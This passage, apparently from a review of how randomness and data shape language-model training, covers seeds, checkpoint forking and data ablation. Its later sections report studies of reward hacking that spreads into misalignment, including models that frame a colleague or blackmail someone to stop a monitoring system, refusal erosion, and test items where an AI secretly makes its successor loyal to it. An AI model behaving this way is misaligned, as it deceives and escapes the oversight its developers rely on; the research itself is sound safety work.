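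The researchers compared each model with the seed-0 model of the same size. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training. For a test with four options that both models choose equally often, p_e is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.5 means the models give the same answer to 62.5 percent of questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, two such models could have identical scores and still give different answers to 375 questions.

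Models can agree without sharing knowledge. The researchers suspect that agreement peaked early because the models all began with the same wrong default answer. The later value of 0.5 also does not apply to much better models, which have to agree more as they approach a perfect score. Two models that each score 95 percent, for example, must give the same answer to at least 90 percent of the questions. Agreement can be low only if the models still make enough mistakes or the questions have no single right answer.

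Many dispositions are open-ended in this way. PolyPythias tested for gender bias, for example by measuring how often a model prefers a male word where a female one would fit equally well. A strong preference for male words appeared fairly suddenly at about the time the models learned gender agreement, but the bias scores varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues think this variation comes more from small, unreliable tests than from real differences between the models. Testing the same models on many more items would show whether this plausible explanation is right.

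Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, made a finer comparison of five of the ten seeds at each size. They looked at the whole probability distribution for the next token at 4,662 places in held-out text. For models p and q, they measured the difference as

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)]

where the sum runs over every possible next token s. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as q gives less probability to the tokens that p expects.

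Until about step 16, all the models treated every token as almost equally likely. By step 256 they had learned how common each word is but made little use of context, and their predictions were very similar. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they began to use context, each in its own way, and their predictions diverged sharply. The larger models then slowly converged again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The loss fell throughout, so the models kept getting better at predicting the text even while they grew less alike.

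By the end of training, the models agreed well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", but their predictions for rare words were further apart than before training. The five seeds included seed 3, whose run at 410 million weights was an outlier, so the results at that size may understate how much ordinary runs converge.

Models that behave alike may still work differently inside. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models work out which sense of a word is meant, as with "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They looked for the attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier words) that connect "lamb" to the word before it. In the main model with 14 million weights, disabling two of these heads made it worse at telling the senses apart.

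The researchers then repeated the search across nine seeds of that model. The ability improved sharply at similar checkpoints in all nine, and the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to the clarifying word was in the third layer in about half the seeds and in the fourth layer in the others. The ability and its timing were convergent, while the location of the mechanism was contingent, much as Lenski's populations had mutations in the same genes but at different places in the DNA. A researcher who wants to monitor or edit a particular head has to find it again after each rerun.

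### Abilities that some runs learn and others don't

For some abilities, chance divides runs into two clusters with few in between, rather than spreading them around a typical value as it mostly has so far. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training hundreds of small networks on each of several tasks. For one task, they trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds at each network size. The smallest networks all failed at the longer problems. At many larger sizes, some seeds produced networks that did well and others produced networks that mostly failed, though all were trained on the same kind of data.

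This bears on a dispute about emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Some researchers think a model needs that size to learn the ability. Others think the jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest a third explanation, which is that the share of runs that learn the ability can rise gradually with size, but a researcher who trains one model at each size will see a jump when a run happens to succeed. Scoring can't be the whole explanation for the clusters, because they remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error. The team also found a minimum size for learning the ability, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

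Another task shows how networks in the two clusters can differ. The researchers trained networks to turn statements into questions, for example "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A network could learn the English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, or a simpler rule, which moves the first auxiliary. Both rules give the same result for every question in the training data. But in a sentence such as "My unicorn that can sing does move", the simpler rule wrongly moves "can" instead of "does".

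Across 80 seeds, most six-layer networks scored 100 percent on sentences where the two rules give different answers, and some scored 0 percent. Most three-layer networks scored around 70 percent because they applied neither rule consistently. The larger networks were more consistent across sentences, but their results varied more between runs. Training on more sentences with the relevant grammatical structure made the English rule more likely, but some runs still learned the other rule even when every sentence of the type the researchers varied favored the English one.

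Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so the researchers approximated reruns with Qwen2.5, an open model family. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights and resumed training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 10 percent of the data, the scores of the 0.5-billion-weight models formed two clusters. One was near 0 percent because those models did not answer in the required format. The other was at or above 25 percent, the expected score from guessing among four options. On the same mixture, the 1.5-billion-weight models all scored around 25 percent or higher.

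These are only partial reruns, because the lower layers started from the same pretrained weights each time. The runs also tested recovery from damage, and the clusters differed mostly in answer format. Still, the distribution of training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the split.

The average across reruns may not describe any of the resulting models. If half of the repair company's retrained models ended 90 percent of their answers with a question and the other half ended 10 percent that way, the average would be 50 percent, which is wrong for every model. Plotting each run separately avoids this mistake.

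### Reward hacking and other dispositions

Researchers have begun to compare runs in the same way for dispositions that matter to safety. One is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score during reinforcement learning by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Earlier work found that models that learn to do this can also become misaligned in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case, which is known as inoculation prompting, can prevent that wider misalignment.

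Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, asked whether documents could replace the instruction. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. They scored the resulting models on ten measures of misalignment, including whether a model would frame a colleague for a violation or blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system.

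The documents increased misalignment. The four runs with documents had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five reward-hacking runs without documents or inoculation. The error bars in the paper's main chart come from test samples pooled across runs, and according to an appendix, such bars can understate the variation between runs. The appendix therefore repeats the comparison with one score per run.

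It uses an exact permutation test. If the documents made no difference, any four of the nine scores would have been equally likely to belong to the runs with documents. There are 126 ways to choose four scores from nine, and only the actual choice gives a difference in averages this large, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. This is the smallest value the test can give with groups of four and five, however large the effect. Without the blackmail test, the p-value rose to 2/126, or 0.016.

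With only three runs in each group, this test can never reach the usual threshold of 0.05. There are 20 ways to split the six runs into two groups, and a two-sided test counts the most extreme split and its mirror image as equally extreme, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

The nine runs also varied only some of the sources of chance. All nine started from the same pretrained model, and the four with document training apparently share a single round of it. A second round might have moved all four scores up or down together. The comparison is between models that had learned to hack, so it doesn't estimate how often this training produces hacking. Jose and Stastny report that models with the document training learned to hack faster and more reliably, and that misalignment didn't rise in the same way in runs that never learned to hack.

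Other dispositions have been less stable across runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) measures how far a model's behavior depends on its reasoning after reinforcement learning that rewards either accuracy or faithful reasoning, with three seeds for each objective. The three runs trained for accuracy gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the three trained for faithfulness gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Each result was statistically significant against that run's own controls, so a study that trained only the second accuracy model could have confidently reported an effect in the opposite direction from the other two.

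By contrast, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports a behavioral difference that held in every run, with three seeds at each of two model sizes. Stricter filtering of the tests used in training led to models whose programs more often exceeded their resource limits. At 32 billion weights, accuracy was 61.7 percent with the strictest filter and 61.6 percent with no filter, so the overall score did not reveal this convergent difference in how the models failed. Three runs were informative because the effect was large compared with the variation between runs.

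### How many reruns a verdict needs

For a claim about what a kind of training produces, the sample size is the number of training runs. Testing one model on ten thousand questions measures that model precisely but doesn't show how another run would turn out. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports repeated fine-tuning runs in which only the seed changed. The variation between runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote.

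For an average over n runs, with m separately drawn questions per run, the standard error is approximately

SE = √[(σ² + v/m) / n]

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and v is the variance of a single answer. Suppose the repair company trains three models and tests each on 200 prompts. The habit appears in about half of the answers, and the true rates differ between runs by a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The standard error is then 5.0 points. If the company treated the 600 answers as independent, it would claim an error of only 2.0 points. Testing each model on 10,000 prompts would reduce the true figure only to 4.6 points, while training twelve models and keeping 200 prompts for each would reduce it to 2.5.

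The calculation is simpler for a trait that each run either has or lacks. If the trait occurs with probability p, it will be absent from all of n independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that remains reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, at the one-sided 95 percent level, makes this probability equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A trait that appeared in none of three runs could still occur in up to 63 percent of runs, at 95 percent confidence, because 0.05^(1/3) is 0.37. For ten runs, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.74, so the limit is 26 percent. If a trait appeared in every run, the same calculation gives a lower limit on how often it occurs, as it did for Lenski's twelve populations.

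| Independent runs | Trait in none: p could be as high as | Trait in all: p could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |

Three runs can therefore rule out that a trait is nearly universal or that it is very rare, but they can show little more. They can also easily miss a cluster. If one run in five falls into the smaller cluster, three runs will miss it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and ten will miss it about 11 percent of the time.

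The table also assumes that each run had a fair chance to develop the trait. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeats an experiment on preventing reward hacking, but with training runs of at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The new training method produced no hacking, but the paper warns that the agents may have been too poorly trained to hack. Running more seeds would not fix this. Researchers first have to check that the models are capable of the behavior, for instance by confirming that they learn it when nothing discourages it.

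The number of reruns needed depends on the decision. Five may be enough to choose between two recipes whose results barely overlap. To rule out with 95% confidence a dangerous disposition that would appear in one run in twenty, a developer needs 59 runs without a case. That is feasible for short post-training runs, such as the 24-step runs in Jose and Stastny's main experiments, but hardly for pretraining a large model. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because of the cost, and the largest comparable set they mention has ten models with seven billion weights each. So for the largest models, most estimates of p will be conditional on one pretrained ancestor.

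## Restarting training from a saved checkpoint

A developer that can't afford dozens of pretraining runs can still copy one partly trained model many times and train each copy further. This forking is the closest machine learning comes to thawing a frozen ancestor, as Lenski's group did in its citrate replays. New runs from scratch show how often a trait appears, while forks from several checkpoints of one run show when the trait became likely in that run.

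### How to fork a run

Suppose the repair company saved a complete checkpoint every 25 steps during the 400 steps of post-training. It wants to know when its model became likely to end answers with a question. It could proceed as follows:

1. Decide in advance what counts as having the habit, such as ending more than half of 200 test answers with a question.
2. Choose a checkpoint and load the weights, the optimizer's state, the step number, the state of the random-number generator and the place in the data.
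3. Continue one copy with nothing changed, and confirm that it matches the original run.
4. Make 20 more copies, and shuffle the remaining batches differently for each.
5. Train every copy to step 400 and count how many have the habit.
6. Repeat from earlier and later checkpoints.

Step 2 includes the optimizer's state because many optimizers move each weight according to a running total of its gradients, such as

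v(t+1) = 0.9 · v(t) + g(t)

where g(t) is the latest gradient. If the gradient has been steady at 2, then v has settled at 20. A restart that loses the optimizer's state begins with v at 0, so its first update is only a tenth as large as it should be. The step number matters because most training programs change the learning rate on a schedule. If the company gets either of these wrong, it disturbs every copy in the same way. It can still compare the copies with each other, but they no longer show what the original run was likely to do.

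Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, took unusual care over these steps in experiments on a very small network. Before measuring anything, Truong resumed training twice from each of three checkpoints, changing nothing, and required the weights, optimizer state and raw outputs to be bitwise identical. Equal accuracy would have been too weak a test, because two runs that have drifted apart can still round to the same score. The program also checked that no copy shared memory with its checkpoint, because if it did, training one branch could have altered the starting point of the next. Truong saved no checkpoints on the first pass, but repeated each run exactly from its seed and saved the model at the chosen steps. Rounding differences usually prevent such exact repetition in large models.

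Suppose 4 of the 20 copies from step 200 develop the habit, compared with 17 of the 20 from step 225. The difference is 65 percentage points, with a standard error of about 12, so something in those 25 steps of the original run made the habit likely. The copies from step 200 trained on other batches at that point. The company can test whether the content of the original 25 batches mattered, or only their order, by returning to step 200 and shuffling just those 25.

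### When the order of the data stops mattering

Much of the early work on forking used image classifiers. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for k steps and made two copies. They trained both copies to the end, with the images in different random orders and with different random alterations. They repeated this for many values of k to find when these random differences stopped affecting the outcome.

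They compared the finished copies by blending their weights. If W₁ and W₂ are the two sets of final weights, then αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α between 0 and 1, is a network on the straight line between them. The researchers measured the error of 30 networks along each line. If the error stayed nearly flat, the copies had reached the same basin, a connected region of good solutions. If it rose 2 percentage points or more above the copies' average, the researchers counted the original network as unstable at step k.

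When they forked at the very start, only the smallest network, which recognized handwritten digits, was stable. For the others, blends of the two copies did no better than random guessing. But they all became stable fairly early, as measured by error on test images. Two networks trained on a set of small images became stable after 1.5 and 3 percent of training, and two larger networks trained on the much bigger ImageNet collection took 16 and 20 percent. Measured by error on the training images, one of the two larger networks became stable later, and the other was not stable at any point the researchers examined.

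Copies forked later have less time to drift apart, which could have made them look stable. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained copies of two of the networks for a full-length run after the fork, whatever the value of k, and restarted the learning-rate schedule. The results were indistinguishable from before, so the shorter time did not explain the stability.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) ran similar experiments in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, calling the original network a parent and its copies children. The parent's first two or three passes through the data determined which basin the children reached. The researchers also switched some networks partway through training to a simpler method that keeps the learned features fixed and adjusts only how the network combines them. This did as well as full training only when the switch came 15 to 45 percent of the way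 through. So the networks had settled on a basin well before they had learned the features they needed.

### Changing a single weight

In both of these studies, the two copies trained on different data from the fork until the end of training, so new disturbances kept arriving. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, wanted to isolate the effect of one disturbance at one moment. They trained a network to time t, made two copies, and added a small change to the weights of one. They then trained both to the end with the same batches and random choices, and compared the results. When they left out the change, the two copies finished exactly alike, so any difference had to come from the change.

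This is the version of Gould's replay in which the start is altered and everything after the alteration is held fixed, so it tests only sensitivity to initial conditions. Ordinary training adds fresh randomness at every step, so its outcomes should vary at least as much.

The main measure was the loss barrier between the two finished copies:

B = max over α of [ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)]

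θ and θ′ are the final weights of the two copies, ℓ is the loss on the training data, and α again runs from 0 to 1. The expression in brackets is the loss of a blended network minus the same blend of the two copies' losses. The researchers calculated it at 11 evenly spaced values of α and took the largest result.

Suppose a network had only one weight, w, and a loss of (w² − 1)², which is zero at w = −1 and w = 1. If one copy ends at −1 and the other at 1, the network halfway between them has w = 0 and a loss of 1, so the barrier is 1. If both copies end at 1, every blend is the same network and the barrier is 0.

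Most of the experiments used a small image classifier trained for 25,000 steps. Changing the weights at the start of training by 0.01 percent of their initial size was enough to produce large barriers. The researchers then made the same kind of change to fewer and fewer weights, until they altered only one out of about a million. The copies still finished in different basins, even though this disturbance was smaller than the one hardware rounding causes.

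The same small changes had much less effect if the researchers waited until 0.5 percent of training, or about 125 steps. After the halfway point, only changes as large as 10 percent of the initial weights produced a measurable barrier. A wider and shallower network was more stable, and so was one whose learning rate rose more slowly at the beginning. Combining the two helped further but did not remove the barriers at the start of training.

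A barrier can arise between two networks that compute the same thing, because the neurons in a layer have no natural order. A network can be rearranged without changing its behavior, but a blend of two differently arranged networks will usually work badly. Kwok and colleagues searched for a rearrangement that would align the copies, but it did not lower the barriers. The search might have missed a better arrangement. However, copies with higher barriers between them also differed more in their internal responses to the same images, which rearrangement can't explain. The copies therefore seem to differ in more than the order of their neurons, although the finished networks all had test accuracies of about 88 to 90 percent.

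The comparison with a butterfly is only partly apt. In a textbook chaotic system, a small difference grows exponentially for a time. Kwok and colleagues measured the barrier and the distance between the copies' weights throughout training, and neither grew exponentially.

Pretrained networks were far more stable. The researchers pretrained a larger classifier on images in 100 categories and fine-tuned it on images in ten. From two later checkpoints, changes of up to 1 percent of the initial weights led to barriers of 0.00. When they reversed the tasks, the barriers were at most 0.01.

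For language models, however, more pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a version of BERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of the five tasks, the final checkpoint had the largest barriers. On one of those two tasks, it still reached the highest accuracy after fine-tuning, 91 percent, compared with 89 and 84 percent from the earlier checkpoints. They found a similar pattern of instability when they fine-tuned OLMo, an open model with a billion weights, on school math problems. They suspect that the models had become too closely fitted to their pretraining text, but did not test this. The fine-tuning results average only two runs each, so they are better evidence that the pattern can occur than of how common it is.

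A barrier is also only indirect evidence about dispositions. Two networks can treat individual examples differently even if they share a basin, and they can have the same accuracy without sharing one. Among the hundred BERTs, different basins did go with different strategies, but the only way to find this out was to test the models on grammar. If the repair company wants to know when its model's habit became likely, it should count how many of the finished copies have the habit.

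### Branches that differ in the last text of pretraining

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, used forks to test a difference in training data and measured a disposition directly. They started from a checkpoint of an OLMo 2 model with a billion weights, after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They forked it into six branches and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a single kind of source:

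- educational web text
- web text selected by a different filter
- writing about norms and how AI models should behave
- safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text

Six separate runs would have required 297 billion tokens of training, while the six branches required only 3 billion beyond the shared checkpoint.

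Every branch then went through the same post-training. The first stage was fine-tuning on 100,000 sample answers, some of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The second was direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The 60,000 pairs came from a general collection that did not target safety, but training on them sharply reduced refusal.

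Lu and colleagues measured the reduction, which they call erosion, as

E = R(before) − R(after)

where R is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses, measured before and after the preference training. After fine-tuning, the web-text branch refused 89.5 percent of harmful requests and the safety-text branch 88.2 percent. They were also close on tests of general ability and of following instructions. The table shows how many points of refusal they then lost on three sets of harmful requests, averaged over three seeds. It includes a version that went straight from the checkpoint to post-training.

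| Text added after the checkpoint | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest (unsafe requests) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 36.7 | 55.0 | 37.8 |
| Web text | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 | 32.2 |
| Safety text | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 | 24.0 |

The web-text branch ended with a refusal rate of about 57 percent and the safety-text branch with about 64 percent, although the safety-text branch had started slightly lower. The web-text branch's refusal rate therefore fell 8.2 points more, and XSTest accounts for about two-thirds of that difference. These figures exclude test requests that also appeared in the sources of the safety text.

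The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if one of ten phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared near its beginning. This test would misclassify an answer that starts with an apology and then complies. But a separate classifier trained to recognize refusals agreed with the phrase test on 97 to 99 percent of the answers and found a similar gap between the branches.

The mathematical text and the second kind of web text gave no protection compared with the first kind of web text, and the writing about norms gave little. The writing about norms contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text did, so the number of those phrases probably doesn't explain by itself why the safety branch kept its refusals. Safety text was the most consistent source of protection, but apparently not the only one. The synthetic educational text is harder to explain, because it gave partial protection,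 and after preference training its branch's refusal rate was not significantly different from the safety branch's.

The order of the text mattered too. In two more late-pretraining branches, Lu and colleagues used both the safety text and the second kind of web text, in opposite orders. Refusal fell by an average of 20.9 points in the branch that ended with safety text and 35.9 points in the branch that began with it.

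The safety branch may have kept its refusals because it was harder to change in general. To test this, the researchers replaced the preference training with reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The two branches learned it about equally well, reaching 59.4 and 58.7 percent accuracy. During this training, the web-text branch lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety-text branch lost 6.1.

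The result also held in a second model family. When a Pythia model with a billion weights was forked at about 50 billion tokens, the refusal rate fell by 25.3 points in the branch trained on web text and by 10.5 points in the branch trained on safety text. This comparison is less clean because the branches had different refusal rates after fine-tuning, 84.3 percent for web text and 79.6 percent for safety text. But the safety branch again started lower and ended higher.

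The three seeds in these experiments covered fine-tuning, preference training and evaluation, so each of the six branches seems to rest on a single pass through its 500 million tokens. Its results could partly reflect chance events in that pass. The researchers trained another branch on safety text without repeating any of it, and it gave similar protection. Together with the order experiment and the Pythia models, this makes chance an unlikely explanation for the main contrast. Chance is harder to rule out for the synthetic text, which has no such support.

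The protection nearly disappeared when the 500-million-token window was a tiny share of earlier training. Calculated on all the test requests, including the overlapping ones, the protection was 9.1 points at the 49-billion-token checkpoint, where the window equaled about 1 percent of earlier training. At 504 billion tokens, the share was 0.1 percent and the protection was 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds. At 4 trillion tokens, the share was 0.0125 percent and the protection was about 0.5 points. By then the model refused nearly every AdvBench request even after preference training, so that test could show little difference.

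Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to the shrinking share. But a later checkpoint is also a more capable model, and its behavior may be harder to change for other reasons. To check, they returned to the 49-billion-token checkpoint, shortened the window, and found clear protection with 50 million tokens and almost none with 5 million. This fits their explanation, but a shorter window also contains less text in total. A more direct test would fork the model at 4 trillion tokens and add 40 billion tokens of safety text, again about 1 percent.

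The comparison between the branches also depends heavily on how a trait is described. On a set of requests that looked dangerous but were harmless or borderline, the safety branch's refusal rate fell 13.5 points less than the web branch's. The safety branch had kept a general tendency to refuse, including when it should have answered. In the Pythia models, however, the two branches refused such requests about equally often after preference training.

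These branches converged on similar refusal rates after fine-tuning, but how much of that refusal survived further training was contingent on the text they were trained on just before fine-tuning. The safety text resembles the potentiating mutations in Lenski's bacteria, which had no obvious effect until a later change depended on them. A developer who found the branches equal after fine-tuning would have had no reason to expect one to lose a third more of its refusals than the other.

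### Whether a checkpoint responds the same way twice

Lu and colleagues treat how a checkpoint responds to further training as a property of that checkpoint. This makes sense only if the checkpoint responds in much the same way each time. Truong measured how consistently checkpoints respond, using a one-layer network that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97.

The intervention was a brief increase in weight decay, a setting that steadily pulls weights toward zero. Truong took 114 checkpoints from 20 runs and continued training from each one in three pairs of branches. Both branches in a pair used the same batches, but one had three times the usual weight decay for 200 steps. The response was the difference between the two branches in the logarithm of their test loss. Each pair had its own sequence of batches, so the response could vary between pairs from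 the same checkpoint.

Reproducibility is the share of the variation in responses that comes from differences between checkpoints:

ρ = σ²_checkpoint / (σ²_checkpoint + σ²_continuation)

After 500 steps, the variance between checkpoints was 0.1334 and the variance between continuations of the same checkpoint was 0.00945, so differences between checkpoints accounted for most of the variation in the response (ρ = 0.934, 95 percent interval 0.894 to 0.967). One standard deviation between checkpoints corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 in the loss, and one between continuations to a factor of about 1.25.

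Reproducibility fell to 0.59 after 1,000 steps and to 0.53 after 2,000, because the differences between continuations grew much faster than the differences between checkpoints. By 2,000 steps, the result from a single pair of branches depended almost as much on the batches that happened to follow as on the checkpoint.

Averaging over several pairs divides the continuation variance by the number of pairs. A researcher would need about eight pairs per checkpoint to bring reproducibility back to 0.9 at 2,000 steps, while one pair is enough at 500 steps. These numbers apply to one tiny network and one kind of intervention, but with any fork, the longer the copies train, the more of them a researcher may need.

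Forking would be less necessary if researchers could predict a checkpoint's response by examining it. Truong calculated 15 measures of each checkpoint's weights, internal activity and gradients. Within a run, adding these measures to the size of the weights and the loss improved predictions of which checkpoints would respond more strongly. Truong then used the measures to match each checkpoint with one from another run that would respond in the same way. The measures appeared to improve the matches by 16.1 percent. But when Truong scrambled the part of the measures that the weights' size and the loss could not predict, 30 percent of the scrambled versions did at least as well.

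The measures may still have contained something useful for matching. Truong added artificial signals of known strength and found that the test became reliable only when a signal was nearly eight times as strong as the one in the real measures, so it could easily have missed a weaker one. Even so, neither these measures nor the standard tests that Lu and colleagues ran after fine-tuning could replace continuing the training to see what happened.

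### What a fork cannot test

All the copies in a fork share whatever happened before the checkpoint, so comparing them can't show its effect. Suppose the repair company forks its model at the end of pretraining, and all 20 copies develop the habit of ending answers with a question. The order of the post-training data evidently doesn't matter. But the habit might depend on customer-service chats in the pretraining text, and training 2,000 more copies from the same checkpoint wouldn't show whether it does. Lenski's group could tell that earlier mutations mattered only because it also restarted evolution from the ancestor.

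A trait that appears in every copy may still not be permanent. The copies show only that it withstands the changes the experimenter made. In the branch that began with safety text, another 500 million tokens of web text removed the protection. The learning rate can also make a trait look more settled than it is, because many schedules reduce the rate toward zero by the end of training, so copies forked late barely change. A researcher can raise the learning rate again, as Frankle and colleagues did, but the copies are then trained differently from the original run.

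Restarts from a single checkpoint share the same past, but forking several runs at the same step can partly make up for this. A researcher could take five models trained with different seeds, continue training each one four times, and separate the effects of chance and history as Travisano did with clones from Lenski's populations. This would show how much the differences produced by the seeds mattered, but it would not test the effect of anything the five models had in common, including their pretraining documents.

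## Removing or replacing part of the training data

The repair company needs a data ablation to find out whether its model's habit of ending answers with a question depends on the customer-service chats in the pretraining text. It has to pretrain a model without the chats, put it through the usual post-training, and check whether it still has the habit.

### The effect of a set of documents

Two models trained on different data can also differ by chance, so the effect of a set of documents has to be an average over runs:

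Δ(S) = E[T(D, r)] − E[T(D without S, r)]

Here D is all the training data, S is the part to remove, r stands for the random choices in a run, and T is the measured trait of the finished model. E is the average over many values of r.

Suppose the company trains four models with the chats and four without them. The table shows the share of answers that end with a question.

| Seed | With the chats | Without the chats |
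|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 70% | 40% |
| Average | 70% | 40% |

The estimated effect is 30 points, with a standard error of about 14. If the company had trained only with seed 2, it would have concluded that the chats reduce the habit by 20 points. With seed 3 alone, it would have put the effect at 60.

Using the same seed for both runs gives them the same initial weights but probably cancels little of the chance variation between them. Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training can send a network to a different basin, and removing thousands of documents is a much larger disturbance.

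The result also depends on what, if anything, replaces the missing documents. The company could train on less text, repeat some of the remaining text or add new text, and each choice is a different experiment.

### Filtering hazardous biology out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text about hazardous biology from a model's pretraining data keeps the model ignorant of the subject. They focused mainly on models with public weights, because anyone can train such a model further and undo the developer's safeguards.

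The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The baseline model trained on all the text. For the strongest filter, the researchers dropped every document containing at least two keywords from a list, which removed 8.42 percent of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage. They repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same amount.

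The main test was a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46 percent of these questions right, so a model can score well above chance without knowing any biology. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

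Later training did little to close the gap. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers, and the filtered models resisted relearning better than models protected only by post-training methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid the best of those methods but taught the filtered models no hazardous biology.

The missing knowledge was narrow, however. The filtered models had not learned certain facts, but when the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the models could answer questions about it well.

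The researchers also tried replacing the hazardous text with false versions written by another AI model. This worked no better than leaving the text out, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the false documents taught the models enough of the vocabulary to guess well.

Filtering has been less reliable against dispositions than against knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects by other researchers that removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from pretraining data. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than models that had seen the harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering can remove precise facts because they come from a small number of documents, while a disposition such as toxicity needs no precise knowledge and can arise from many kinds of text. They also speculate that a model may need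 some exposure to bad behavior to learn to avoid it. Their own experiments tested only knowledge.

### Filtering text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to a disposition. Pretraining text contains a lot of writing about AI, including science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about models that deceive their developers. The researchers wanted to know whether models learn from this writing how an AI is expected to behave.

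The researchers also trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their filter searched for keywords about AI in general and about hostile fictional machines. It flagged 9.3 percent of the main pretraining data and 7.9 percent of the data for a shorter later stage. The researchers replaced the flagged documents with repeats of other documents. For other models, they kept all the text and added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves either well or badly.

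The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered an AI assistant two actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making its successor loyal to it. The researchers drew 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety and based the synthetic documents on those questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

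| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |
| AI text filtered out, plus well-behaved AIs | 4% | 4% |

Filtering reduced misaligned choices by 14 points on the first set of questions and 18 on the second. This moved the model's rate of misaligned choices away from 50 percent, the rate expected from picking at random. If filtering had only made the model ignorant of the subject, the rate should have moved towards 50 percent.

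The filter removed most writing about AI, whether favorable or not, so this effect can be attributed only to such writing in general. The evidence that unfavorable depictions in particular cause misalignment is weaker. Adding stories of badly behaved AIs raised the score by 6 points on the questions those stories were based on and had no effect on the other questions.

Adding examples of good behavior worked much better than removing text, though the kind of example mattered. Tice and colleagues found that fiction with kindly AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, helped far less than documents about the high-stakes choices in the test.

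All the models then went through the same post-training, with about 2 million sample conversations followed by preference training. This narrowed the differences but did not remove them. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs.

The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs was more misaligned than the unfiltered model before post-training but less misaligned after it. Tice and colleagues think early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in post-training. If so, the sign of an ablation effect can depend on whether researchers measure it before or after post-training.

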